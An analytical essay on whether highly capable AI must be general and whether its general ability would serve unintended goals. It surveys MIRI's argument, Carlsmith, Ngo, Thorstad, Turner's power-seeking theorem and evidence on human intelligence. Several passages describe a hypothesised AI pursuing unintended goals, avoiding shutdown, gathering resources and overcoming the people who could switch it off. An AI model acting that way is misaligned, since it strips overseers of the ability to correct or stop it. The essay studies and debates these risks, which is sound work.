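# Whether highly capable AI has to be general, and whether its general ability would serve unintended goals

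## What is the claim, and what does "general" mean in it?

A specialised artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chess program, does the one task, or narrow family of tasks, that people built or trained it for. A system with general ability is skilled at a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The nearest examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, are mostly worried about systems with general ability. Part of their reasoning rests on two claims, which together make up the generality premise. The route claim is that general ability is the easiest way to overcome hard, varied and unforeseen obstacles. The redirection claim is that a system would use this ability for whatever goals it has, including goals nobody intended.

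The premise is only part of an argument for catastrophe. One group that defends the whole argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. The pieces are all in MIRI's *The Problem*, an introductory essay. Put in order, with the generality premise spelled out, they are:

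1. People want AI systems to carry out long, difficult projects in a world that keeps producing obstacles nobody listed beforehand.
2. The easiest way to get a system that can do this is to build or train one with a general ability to overcome obstacles. (This is the route claim.)
3. A system that succeeds at such projects is goal-directed: it keeps steering towards some outcome when obstacles arise, whatever goes on inside it.
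4. Developers cannot reliably choose that outcome, so some of these systems will have an unintended goal, an outcome that neither developers nor users wanted them to pursue.
5. The system's general ability serves the unintended goal as well as it would have served the intended one. (This is the redirection claim.)
6. Very different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. (This is instrumental convergence.)
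7. People hold the resources and can switch the system off. They are therefore among its obstacles, and a system with enough ability will overcome them too.

Without step 2, the other steps still apply to specialised systems, but the harm is limited to their specialities. Without step 5, a system might have a bad goal but lack the competence to pursue it, because its skills would work only on the tasks its developers had in mind.

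Other well-known versions have no separate premise about generality. Joe Carlsmith's version, which the philosopher David Thorstad restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), has six premises: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will scale up until all of humanity is disempowered; and that will be an existential catastrophe. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) uses four: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. In both versions, generality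 is implicit in the words "powerful" and "intelligent", so a reader can grant that people will build powerful systems without noticing that the argument also depends on those systems being general.

### Instrumental convergence

Step 6 has its own literature, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. He wrote that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that the claim about what agents will pursue is inferred from the claim about what would help them. Money would help with most of my goals, but whether I will pursue it is a separate question. Even if I do, it doesn't follow that I would rob a bank if I could get away with it, because I also care about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs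 a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Their model is an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each of which pays some reward. The power of a state $s$ is, roughly, how well an agent starting there can expect to do at its best, averaged over the rewards it might have:

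$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best available policy under rewards $R$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite. If the futures available after one move include a relabelled copy of those available after a second, then the first move is better under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards between states as the second is. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so under most shufflings it is worse than moves that keep options open.

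Thorstad has three objections to the theorem. First, it concerns avoiding shutdown, which falls some way short of seizing control of the world. Second, its result depends on how one draws the states. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents would enter the network and stay there. Either that trick works and the threat has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat the network as no different from being off, and counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. The third objection seems to me the most serious for a forecast. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off. Most shufflings of those numbers would make it do otherwise, but that tells us little about what it will do unless we also know that training picks values more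 or less by shuffling.

None of this contradicts the modest claim that resources and continued operation are useful for most goals. The open question is how hard a system would push for them and what else it would weigh them against. MIRI expects very capable systems to hold to their targets regardless of what gets in the way, while Thorstad's bank example assumes an agent with several values that limit one another. The argument therefore depends on steps 3 to 5, which concern what goals the system has and how single-mindedly it applies its abilities to them.

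### How strong does the route claim have to be?

The claim that hard tasks call for general ability could mean at least three things. General ability might be logically required, so that nothing else could do these tasks. It might be the most efficient route, with alternatives that are possible but take far more resources. Or it might be what developers choose to build, for whatever reason.

The logical version of the claim is hard to believe, because for any fixed list of tasks, one could in principle build a separate system for each. Narrow systems can also handle some situations that nobody foresaw. Chess programs regularly face positions that no programmer foresaw, and they need no ability outside chess to deal with them. So unforeseen obstacles don't by themselves show that a system has to be general, even though nobody can build a specialist for a problem nobody has thought of.

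The distinction in Ngo's report between task-based and generalisation-based AI is useful for the cheapest-route version of the claim. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task, much as electricity is a general technology but each use needs its own appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no training on them, by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example in 2020 was GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word, which then did well on other language tasks without further training. He treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary.

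Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever training data are plentiful, perhaps covering most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. For a job like chief executive, he expected generalisation to succeed first. Setting a company's direction or choosing whom to hire depends on the industry, the competitors, the government and how all of these will change, and there are too few chief executives to learn from and no good way to simulate the job. He did not rule out that an enormous engineering effort could train a system for the job directly, so his claim is about which approach takes less effort, and evidence about that could overturn it.

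The weakest version, about developers' choices, is the easiest to support. MIRI opens its essay by observing that the leading AI companies say they want AI general enough to do anything a human can do.

Which of these versions the argument needs depends on its conclusion. The weakest is enough to forecast that dangerous general systems are on the way, because step 5 doesn't depend on why developers built them. But developers who merely prefer general systems could be persuaded or compelled to build specialised ones, and if those did the work nearly as well, avoiding the danger would require little sacrifice. MIRI wants to rule that out. It holds that the same mechanism makes an AI both useful for long projects and dangerous, which requires the middle version, with a large gap in cost. The middle version also covers a case the weakest one misses, in which developers train a system for a single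 hard job and get general ability without seeking it. Neither conclusion needs the logical version, so critics who refute only that version do little to weaken the argument.

### Four things called "general"

So far "general" has meant skill at a wide range of tasks. But people use the word for at least four properties, and an argument that establishes one can easily be mistaken for an argument that establishes another.

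- Breadth is the range of different tasks a system can do.
- Speed of learning is how little data or practice it needs to pick up a new task.
- Flexibility is how well it gets round obstacles within one domain.
- Redirectability is the capacity of the same skills to serve different goals.

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is a good test case because MIRI uses it as a model of goal-directed behaviour. It keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. When the opponent blocks one plan, it finds another at once, and it allows for obstacles many moves before they arise. It even shows instrumental convergence on a small scale, in that it captures pieces and narrows the opponent's options because doing so helps it win. On flexibility, it does better than any human, but it has almost no breadth. None of its moves corresponds to borrowing money or keeping somebody away from the power switch,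 so it can't do anything about obstacles posed by people outside the game. It also couldn't learn a different game by playing a few rounds.

A system can be redirectable without being general. Stockfish can't be asked to play for a draw, but a programmer could rewrite the rule it uses to score positions, and the same search would then look for ways to lose. Its skill within chess is therefore not tied to winning. This is a very clear example of the redirection claim, but it depends on the scoring rule being a separate part that a person can replace, which may not be true of other systems.

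MIRI grants that goal-directedness is not enough for superintelligence, "or Stockfish would be a superintelligence". The example also bears on the route claim, because even if hard tasks demand flexibility and persistence, it doesn't follow that they demand breadth. That conclusion also requires the obstacles to come from many domains at once, which is plausible for running a company and false for chess. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, adds this premise when he describes a large and surprising world that rewards a "robust generalist wrench-remover".

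Ngo thinks several of these properties are connected. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he listed three ways to think about generality: coping with many environments, learning efficiently, and acting coherently over days or months. In a narrow domain, he said, a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb. Memorising stops working when the system faces a wide range of environments, long stretches of time or very little data, and it then needs something that can do more with less. If he is right, a system trained for any one of the three would tend to acquire the others. This is a hypothesis about how such systems work internally, and Ngo admits that nobody can yet describe general intelligence in mechanistic detail.

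### Definitions and measures

The best-known definition ties the properties together by fiat. "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," wrote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward it can expect in environment $\mu$, which by stipulation never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which carries a small weight, and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it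 below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Nobody can compute $K$, so nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempted a version that could score real programs. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares with Legg and Hutter's, instead emphasizes adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, so it is closer to speed of learning.

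For the generality premise, Legg and Hutter's definition has two drawbacks. First, it makes breadth part of what "intelligent" means, so "a highly intelligent AI would be general" is true by definition and gives no support to the route claim. (Legg and Hutter allow that even humans may not score well, since so much of the brain is specialised for handling our senses; whether people are general is a separate dispute.) Second, as Ngo notes in a comment on his report, the goal in this framework comes with the environment, as a reward signal. A high-scoring agent therefore pursues whatever reward it is offered, which makes it redirectable by construction. The redirection claim, however, is about a system that has already come out of training with a goal of its own.

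Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, by contrast, measure generality and capability separately. They rank a pool of tasks by difficulty and plot how often an agent succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls. In their toy example, an agent has to reach a goal square on a grid, and a grid's difficulty is the chance that an agent moving at random would fail. Suppose one agent solves every grid up to difficulty 0.5 and none beyond it, while another solves half the grids at every level. Both have a capability of 0.5. The first is as general as it could be, because it leaves no easy grid unsolved. The second is a specialist, resembling an agent they describe that reaches the goal only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid.

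This allows for agents that are general but weak, such as one that finds only nearby goals, and for agents that are strong but narrow. It also turns the route claim into one that could be false, namely that past a certain difficulty, high capability is hard to get without high generality. How general an agent looks depends heavily on the pool of problems. Stockfish may look perfectly general if it is tested only on chess problems. If the pool also includes law, plumbing and biology, its curve goes flat, because at every level of difficulty it solves only the chess problems.

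Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with both capability and generality, though generality also has advantages. An assistant that reliably handles every easy task is more predictable than one with unexplained gaps. For a fixed amount of capability, a more general system also performs worse on the hardest tasks, where they think the greater dangers may lie.

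## Why would hard obstacles call for a general ability?

A specialist can outscore a general system of equal capability on the hardest problems, so difficulty alone is no reason to expect generality. Defenders of the route claim have in mind the difficulty of long projects in the open world, where many kinds of obstacles arise and nobody can list them beforehand.

### Staying on target

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* starts from two things people had noticed about AI by 2023. Systems were poor at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and they didn't seem to want anything much. Soares thinks these are more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes like this:

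1. A long task means steering a complicated world into an outcome that is hard to reach, while the world keeps producing surprises.
2. To succeed, a system has to work out what the world is like, how to get around in it and how to get past each obstacle.
3. After each obstacle, it has to turn back towards the same outcome. If it went after a new target every time something blocked it, it would rarely hit the one it started with.
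4. So, seen from outside, a system that succeeds at long tasks keeps heading for some outcome whatever gets in its way.

Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and it amounts to being goal-directed. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk that way. (He adds, with less argument, that the outcome need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue.)

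He admits that the essay is vague and that the connection seems almost tautological. That is about right for persistence, since a system that reliably reaches an outcome despite obstacles has to keep heading for that outcome. Generality comes in only at step 2, which assumes the obstacles are too varied to get past without a broad understanding of the world. A persistent scheduler with a thousand narrow skills would also satisfy all four steps if those skills covered whatever obstacles came up, so the route claim needs a reason to think they wouldn't.

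In a review posted under Soares's essay, a reader explains what the argument implies for developers. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't doggedly pursue long-term goals, but investors who want an AI that can found and run a company see this as a defect and pay people to fix it. The reviewer says developers could avoid the problem by keeping humans in the loop and not building systems that carry out long projects by themselves. How much they would give up by doing so depends on how much of the work people would have to keep.

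### Four properties of hard tasks

A fuller argument comes from Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They reserve the word "hard" for tasks with four properties:

- The search space is large. The task takes many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences succeeds.
- The task is outcome-oriented, meaning that people can describe the result they want but not the steps. Asking someone to bake a cake is more outcome-oriented than handing them exact instructions.
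- It is novel, in that the system has to do things it was not initially trained to do. This is a matter of degree, running from copying the training data, through finding new strategies in Go, to inventing special relativity from scratch.
- It is diverse, in that success takes a wide range of skills.

The argument's main example is science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. A cure for cancer is easy to describe, as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can write down the steps for finding one. Many of the obstacles also fall outside the obvious speciality. Someone designing a fusion rocket has to test the supplier's steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate or find another supplier. An advanced coding assistant will sometimes have to track down a hardware fault.

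Barnett and Gillen then give two reasons why a system that copes with all this would work out its strategies as it goes. First, this takes less computation. Every way past an obstacle takes some computation to find, either during training or when the obstacle arises, and finding them all in advance would mean computing a huge number that will never be needed. Second, if developers can't list the obstacles, a store of ready-made answers will contain nothing for a new class of them, but a system that keeps track of the outcome it is aiming for can at least try to devise something.

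Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used bureaucracy to make a similar point in a 2021 online conversation with Ngo. When people don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, they write a book of regulations instead. But achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes complicated behaviour. The regulations would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to work as well as someone pursuing the goal directly.

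These arguments make a good case for working things out on the spot over looking them up, but that takes only flexibility, which Stockfish has even though it is narrow. Only the fourth property, diversity, calls for breadth, and it does so by definition, because a diverse task is one that takes many skills. It could still be false that curing cancer is such a task, or that one system has to have all the skills.

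Barnett and Gillen's step from old obstacles to new ones has a similar gap. They say a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another from roughly the same reference class. That is reasonable, but a lot depends on how wide the class is. An AI that has designed, modelled, tested and refined rocket parts many times can probably do so again, but that doesn't show it can negotiate with a steelmaker. Barnett and Gillen accept that robustness has limits. For example, a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They assume a system that generalises well enough to do hard tasks, so they describe what such a system would be like and leave open whether anyone can build it.

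### Learning during the task

Even a very broad system would not start a project like this with everything it needs. It will lack some facts, such as a physical constant or the contents of an operating manual, and some skills, a few of which won't exist yet. Barnett and Gillen point out that scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to approximate difficult integrals. Earlier training could not have covered these methods. Discoveries also depend on one another. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could work out how nerve cells carry signals because somebody had noticed that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to insert electrodes into.

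A human supervisor could watch the system and decide what it should learn next. Barnett and Gillen think this would limit research to roughly human speed, because the supervisor would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's skills. If the supervisor instead trained the system in whatever it asked for, the system would effectively be directing its own learning, although the supervisor could still refuse obviously harmful requests.

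How much this matters depends on how much faster one wants the research to go. Barnett and Gillen imagine a system that makes it thirty times faster, which they equate with doing 97% of the work. If people keep a tenth of the work, do it at their old pace, and can't do it alongside the rest, the project goes at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are. For the project to go thirty times faster, people can keep no more than a thirtieth of the work, so the AI has to deal with nearly every kind of bottleneck. Tools that did half the work almost instantly would be enough to double the speed, and those tools could be narrow. Someone who would be happy with a doubling therefore has much less reason to accept the route claim.

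The argument from learning also supports a different kind of generality than the argument about diverse obstacles does. It calls for a system that learns new skills quickly, though it might start with few. The system would become broader as the project went on, and its developers might not know in advance what it would be able to do by the end.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the arguments from cost and coverage easier to assess. Suppose that a specialised solution costs 1 for each kind of obstacle. General ability costs 90 once, plus 0.1 for each kind of obstacle, to adapt it. For $n$ kinds of obstacle, the two routes cost:

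$$C_{\text{specialised}}=n,\qquad C_{\text{general}}=90+0.1\,n$$

The two routes take equal resources at 100 kinds of obstacle. With 30 kinds, the specialised route takes 30 units and the general one 93. With 300 kinds, the specialised route takes 300 and the general one 120. If the world contains enough kinds of obstacle, general ability takes fewer resources overall, even though it would take far more than a specialised ability to deal with any one kind.

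That calculation assumes that developers know which kinds to prepare for. Now suppose that a project meets 50 obstacles, and that each has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of being of a kind nobody foresaw. The chance of meeting no unforeseen kind at all is

$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. On average there will be five such obstacles. If even one is enough to stop a project that relies on ready-made specialists, the project will almost certainly fail.

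This poor result for specialised systems depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each obstacle has a 1% chance of being of an unforeseen kind, instead of 10%, a specialised system finishes the project about 61% of the time. General ability also has to be very reliable before it helps much. At the original 10%, a general system that gets past every foreseen obstacle and nine out of ten unforeseen ones has a 99% chance at each obstacle, so it also finishes about 61% of the time. If it gets past only half of the unforeseen ones, it finishes about 8% of the time.

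The model's most doubtful assumption is that an unforeseen obstacle ends the project. Often people can work around the obstacle, or pause the project while they build the missing tool. At the prices above, five extra tools cost 5, far less than 90. So on cost alone, a project with 50 obstacles should use specialists and add missing tools as the need appears. A general system is better only if adding tools is too slow, or if people can't tell what is missing. The argument therefore depends heavily on Barnett and Gillen's claim about human supervisors. Without it, unforeseen obstacles cause delays, and the reason to prefer a general system is speed.

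The figure of 90 was also made up, and the real one can't be worked out from the arguments of Soares or of Barnett and Gillen. If it were 900, the two routes would cost the same at 1,000 kinds. Specialised solutions may share parts, so that the hundredth costs less than the first. But a developer can spread the cost of general ability over thousands of unrelated projects, and a set of specialised solutions needs something to recognise which one a situation calls for. The model also assumes that both routes do each job equally well, and it counts only what developers pay, not any harm to others.

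Finally, the number of kinds of obstacle depends on how much their solutions have in common. Stockfish meets new positions all the time, but one search procedure handles them all, so they count as a single kind. If a similar method worked for most of biology, a disease that seemed to involve hundreds of kinds of obstacle might involve a dozen.

### Too few examples to learn from

Ngo argues that there is too little data to train an AI specifically to be a chief executive, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and no good way to simulate the job. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result, but a chief executive may wait years to see whether a strategy was any good, and by then the market has changed.

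A specialist has to learn from examples of its own task, so this scarcity limits it directly. A general system can make up for the scarcity by using what it learned on other tasks, if the skills carry over. A chief executive, for example, needs some skill in law, negotiation and forecasting, which all leave long written records. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that AI systems transfer skills in this way. Its advantage over the cost example is that it needs only one kind of obstacle, rather than hundreds, as long as examples of that kind are rare.

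Scarce data is also a problem for training a general system directly on long projects. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how serious this problem is in their comments on Ngo's written case. Ngo expected most of the danger to come from systems that developers reward for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He thought such systems were a long way off, because real-world feedback is slow and artificial environments that are rich enough are hard to build. Yudkowsky didn't expect the need for these environments to cause much delay, because posing a difficult problem is generally easier than solving it. If he is right, dangerous general systems could come sooner. But developers could then build practice environments for specialists as well, and the data argument would be much weaker for any job they could simulate.

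The length of a task is also a matter of degree. Ngo told Filan that he expected systems to work competently for minutes, then hours, then perhaps a day, before they could manage the six months or a year it takes to start a company or do long-term research. He guessed that each tenfold increase would be about as hard as the last. If he is right, developers will keep lengthening the tasks their products can do, and the pressure towards generality will build as they go, without their ever facing a single choice between narrow and general systems.

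### Theorems and nanomachinery

The history of AI gives some reason not to infer that a task takes general ability just because it is hard. In the September 2021 document on which he and Yudkowsky exchanged comments, Ngo observed that AI had met several grand challenges with systems much less general than people had expected. People once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is essentially useless for real-world tasks. The systems that beat people at Go, StarCraft and Dota, and the one that predicted how proteins fold, were nowhere near generalising to anything else. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

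Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends. He was less comfortable with an AI that designs nanomachinery, where proteins build factories that then build the machines. He called the two "legitimately different orders of problem".

Yudkowsky had explained some of the difference earlier that month, in his first conversation with Ngo. He could imagine a "shallow mind" proving the ABC Conjecture, a problem in number theory. It would memorise a great many fairly shallow patterns of proof by practising against itself, and then search very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. He and Ngo agreed that science is harder, partly because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky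 gave two further reasons. A system doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs a model of that world. Many ways of doing science also require it to design experiments, which means planning actions for what their consequences will reveal.

The entries below show how the four properties apply to the tasks in this debate. They are rough judgements, and some could go the other way.

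| Task | Large search space | Outcome known, steps unknown | New to the system | Many different skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or Go | Yes | Yes | Positions are, rules aren't | No |
| Writing simple code | Small | Partly | Slightly | No |
| Producing a machine-checkable proof | Yes | Yes | Perhaps new methods | Probably few |
| Analysing data that others collected | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some |
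| Designing nanomachinery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curing cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns separate the tasks that specialised systems have mastered from the ones they haven't. The first two don't, because chess has an enormous search space and nobody can write down the winning moves in advance. That fits the history Ngo described, since people were impressed by how hard chess is for a human and paid less attention to how little of the world it involves. Judging a task by its difficulty for humans can also mislead in the other direction. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* contrasts repairing a sink with formally proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A plumber can do the repair in a morning, but only the state of the sink can show whether it succeeded. Mathematicians failed to prove the theorem for over three centuries,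 yet the rules of the proof system are enough to determine whether a formal proof is correct.

Fermat's Last Theorem also appears on Barnett and Gillen's list of example projects, next to the Apollo Program. It probably belongs there as a human achievement, since mathematicians had to invent new methods and persuade one another that they worked. But a request for a machine-checkable proof looks more like Go. Barnett and Gillen say that an AI for mathematics has to communicate extremely complicated results to people, and might need to develop a new formalism for this. Yudkowsky's exception is for a system that never has to explain its theorems to anyone. So the same theorem can require more or less generality depending on what people want from the answer, which gives whoever sets the task some control.

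Ngo doubted that there was a sharp line. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and reading a file of results from a particle collider is very different from steering a body through the world. He thought a system could have a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, enough for useful science but much less than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to produce any. In the sixteenth century, asking for one mRNA vaccine would have been about as unreasonable as asking for millions. The analogy works if the ability resembles a vaccine factory, which is useless until it is nearly complete. Ngo's counterexample is a system that runs experiments well for a few days and then, like the language models of 2021, loses track of what it is doing, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. If such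 systems do useful research, the ability does come in small amounts.

A disagreement about which tasks matter lay behind this. Yudkowsky wanted what he calls a pivotal act, something an AI could do that would stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He said he would switch to research on theorem-proving AI at once if a machine-readable proof could achieve that, because such a system might well be much easier to build without it becoming an agent, but he knew of no theorem that would do it. Ngo hoped that AIs with limited agency could do enough research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, to make later, more general AIs safer. Barnett and Gillen grant that AI can be economically useful and safe on tasks without the four properties, such as writing fairly simple code. The argument from hard obstacles gives a company that sells that kind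 of help no reason to build anything more general.

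## What does the human case show?

The arguments from cost and coverage are abstract, but defenders of the route claim also have a real example to point to, namely people. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams because natural selection gave each an instinct for it. Nobody's ancestors survived by doing calculus or designing spacecraft, yet people do both, with brains only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. The argument from evolution goes like this:

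1. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and having children, which meant finding food, escaping predators and dealing with one another.
2. It did not reward mathematics or engineering, which came much too late.
3. The minds it produced can do mathematics and engineering anyway.
4. So the old demands led to something that also works on tasks that had no part in shaping it.
5. Selection tends to favour cheap solutions. So general ability can be the easiest answer to many narrow demands.

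If the same is true of AI, developers who train a system on enough narrow tasks may get one that can do many other things, whether or not they wanted that.

Step 4 is easier to believe if different tasks share hidden parts. A smith and a ship's captain seem to do unrelated work, but both plan in stages and correct their movements as they go, so a brain that gets better at planning and correcting gets better at both jobs. Step 5 is weaker. Almost every other species survives without anything like calculus. Selection also makes small changes to whatever already exists, so it tends to produce designs that are easy to reach from that starting point, which may not be the most efficient overall.

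### Carlsen and the computers

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, deny in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people are general. They think the usual view is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, so walking feels easier to us than chess, even though computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well.

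Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet any good chess program beats him, and such programs are no longer particularly hard to write. So Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and we overlook this because everyone we compare him with has the same limits.

LeCun had already started a public argument about this in December 2025. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that he said on a podcast that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that, in theory, a brain can learn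 anything computable given enough time, memory and data, because it is approximately a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people with brains "evolved for hunter gathering" invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans have neither universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, nor the general kind that Hassabis describes. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains were, they argue, human intelligence still wouldn't be general, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

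They are right that the Turing machine doesn't help. Apart from its limited memory, an old home computer is one too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much a mind can learn from the time and data it has. But it shouldn't be measured against "all possible problems" either. Nearly all of them are arbitrary pairings of inputs with outputs that follow no pattern, and failing at those doesn't stop anyone from curing cancer or running a company. The route claim is about obstacles that come up in the world, and people can deal with a great many of those. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a short reply on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument. If one sister is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it would be silly to insist that nobody can compare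 them.

The Carlsen example can also be used to argue for general ability. His ancestors evolved without chess, yet he learned it well enough to beat every other human. When people wanted better chess than their brains could manage, they used their other skills to build machines that played it. The example shows that a specialized system can win easily at a well-defined task once somebody has built it, but building the chess machines took people who could do more than play chess.

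The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The goal they propose for AI is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do. Such a system would be general in the sense of learning fast, even if its makers didn't call it general. Their real disagreement with the route claim comes from a separate argument, that specialists will outperform generalists when resources are limited.

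### Why do test scores go together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. This is one of the most reliable findings from more than a century of research on human intelligence. A single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews this work and the evidence from animals. The journal published the review with 28 commentaries, many of them critical.

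The obvious explanation of *g* is that people have a general ability and some have more of it than others. There are at least three rivals:

- Separate abilities may start out independent and then help one another as a child develops. A better memory, for example, could help with vocabulary, which helps with reasoning.
- Different tests may draw on some of the same processes, such as attention, along with others that only one type of test needs. Kovacs and Conway, who hold this view, think *g* results from the correlations and doesn't cause them.
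- Harmful mutations may damage many abilities at once. Arden and Zietsch, in their commentary on the review, therefore expect to find *g* in most animal species, including any that have no general intelligence.

Some invented numbers show how the last explanation could work. Suppose a mind consists of ten modules with no skills in common, and there is one test for each. People also differ in their overall physical condition, which accounts for a third of the variation in every score. Any two tests then have a correlation $r$ of 1/3, and the largest factor that a statistician can extract from $n=10$ such tests accounts for

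$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}=\frac{1+9\times\frac{1}{3}}{10}=0.4$$

of the total. That is the 40% found in people, although nothing learned in one module would ever help with another.

If there is a core ability, training it should improve performance on tests that have little in common with the training. In mice, working-memory training raised *g*. In people, the evidence is disputed. Another commentary, by Arslan and colleagues, cites a 2014 review that found existing studies couldn't establish such an effect.

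Even the first explanation would give little support to the argument from evolution, because *g* describes how people differ from one another, while the argument needs a comparison between species that explains why humans can do so much that chimpanzees can't. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that *g* is a property of a population and doesn't measure how general any one person is. A population of identical people would have no *g*, however many things each of them could do. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to the whole review on similar grounds. They call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it supports conclusions about how minds work or evolved.

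### Mice, monkeys and birds

The best evidence for a general factor within a species comes from mice. Most mouse studies find one that accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation and correlates with attention, working memory and success at simple reasoning tasks, though at least one study, of 60 mice, found none. Results for apes conflict. One team gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor in either group. Another gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same battery and found one.

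Burkart and colleagues also compare whole species. In an analysis of 24 groups of primates, a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. In another, of 62 species, a factor accounted for 65% of the variation in behaviour such as tool use, innovation and social learning. They argue that separate modules would instead give each species its own mixture of strengths, depending on the problems it faced, and no species would consistently do better than others. The factor also rises with brain size, whereas a specialised skill needs very little brain tissue.

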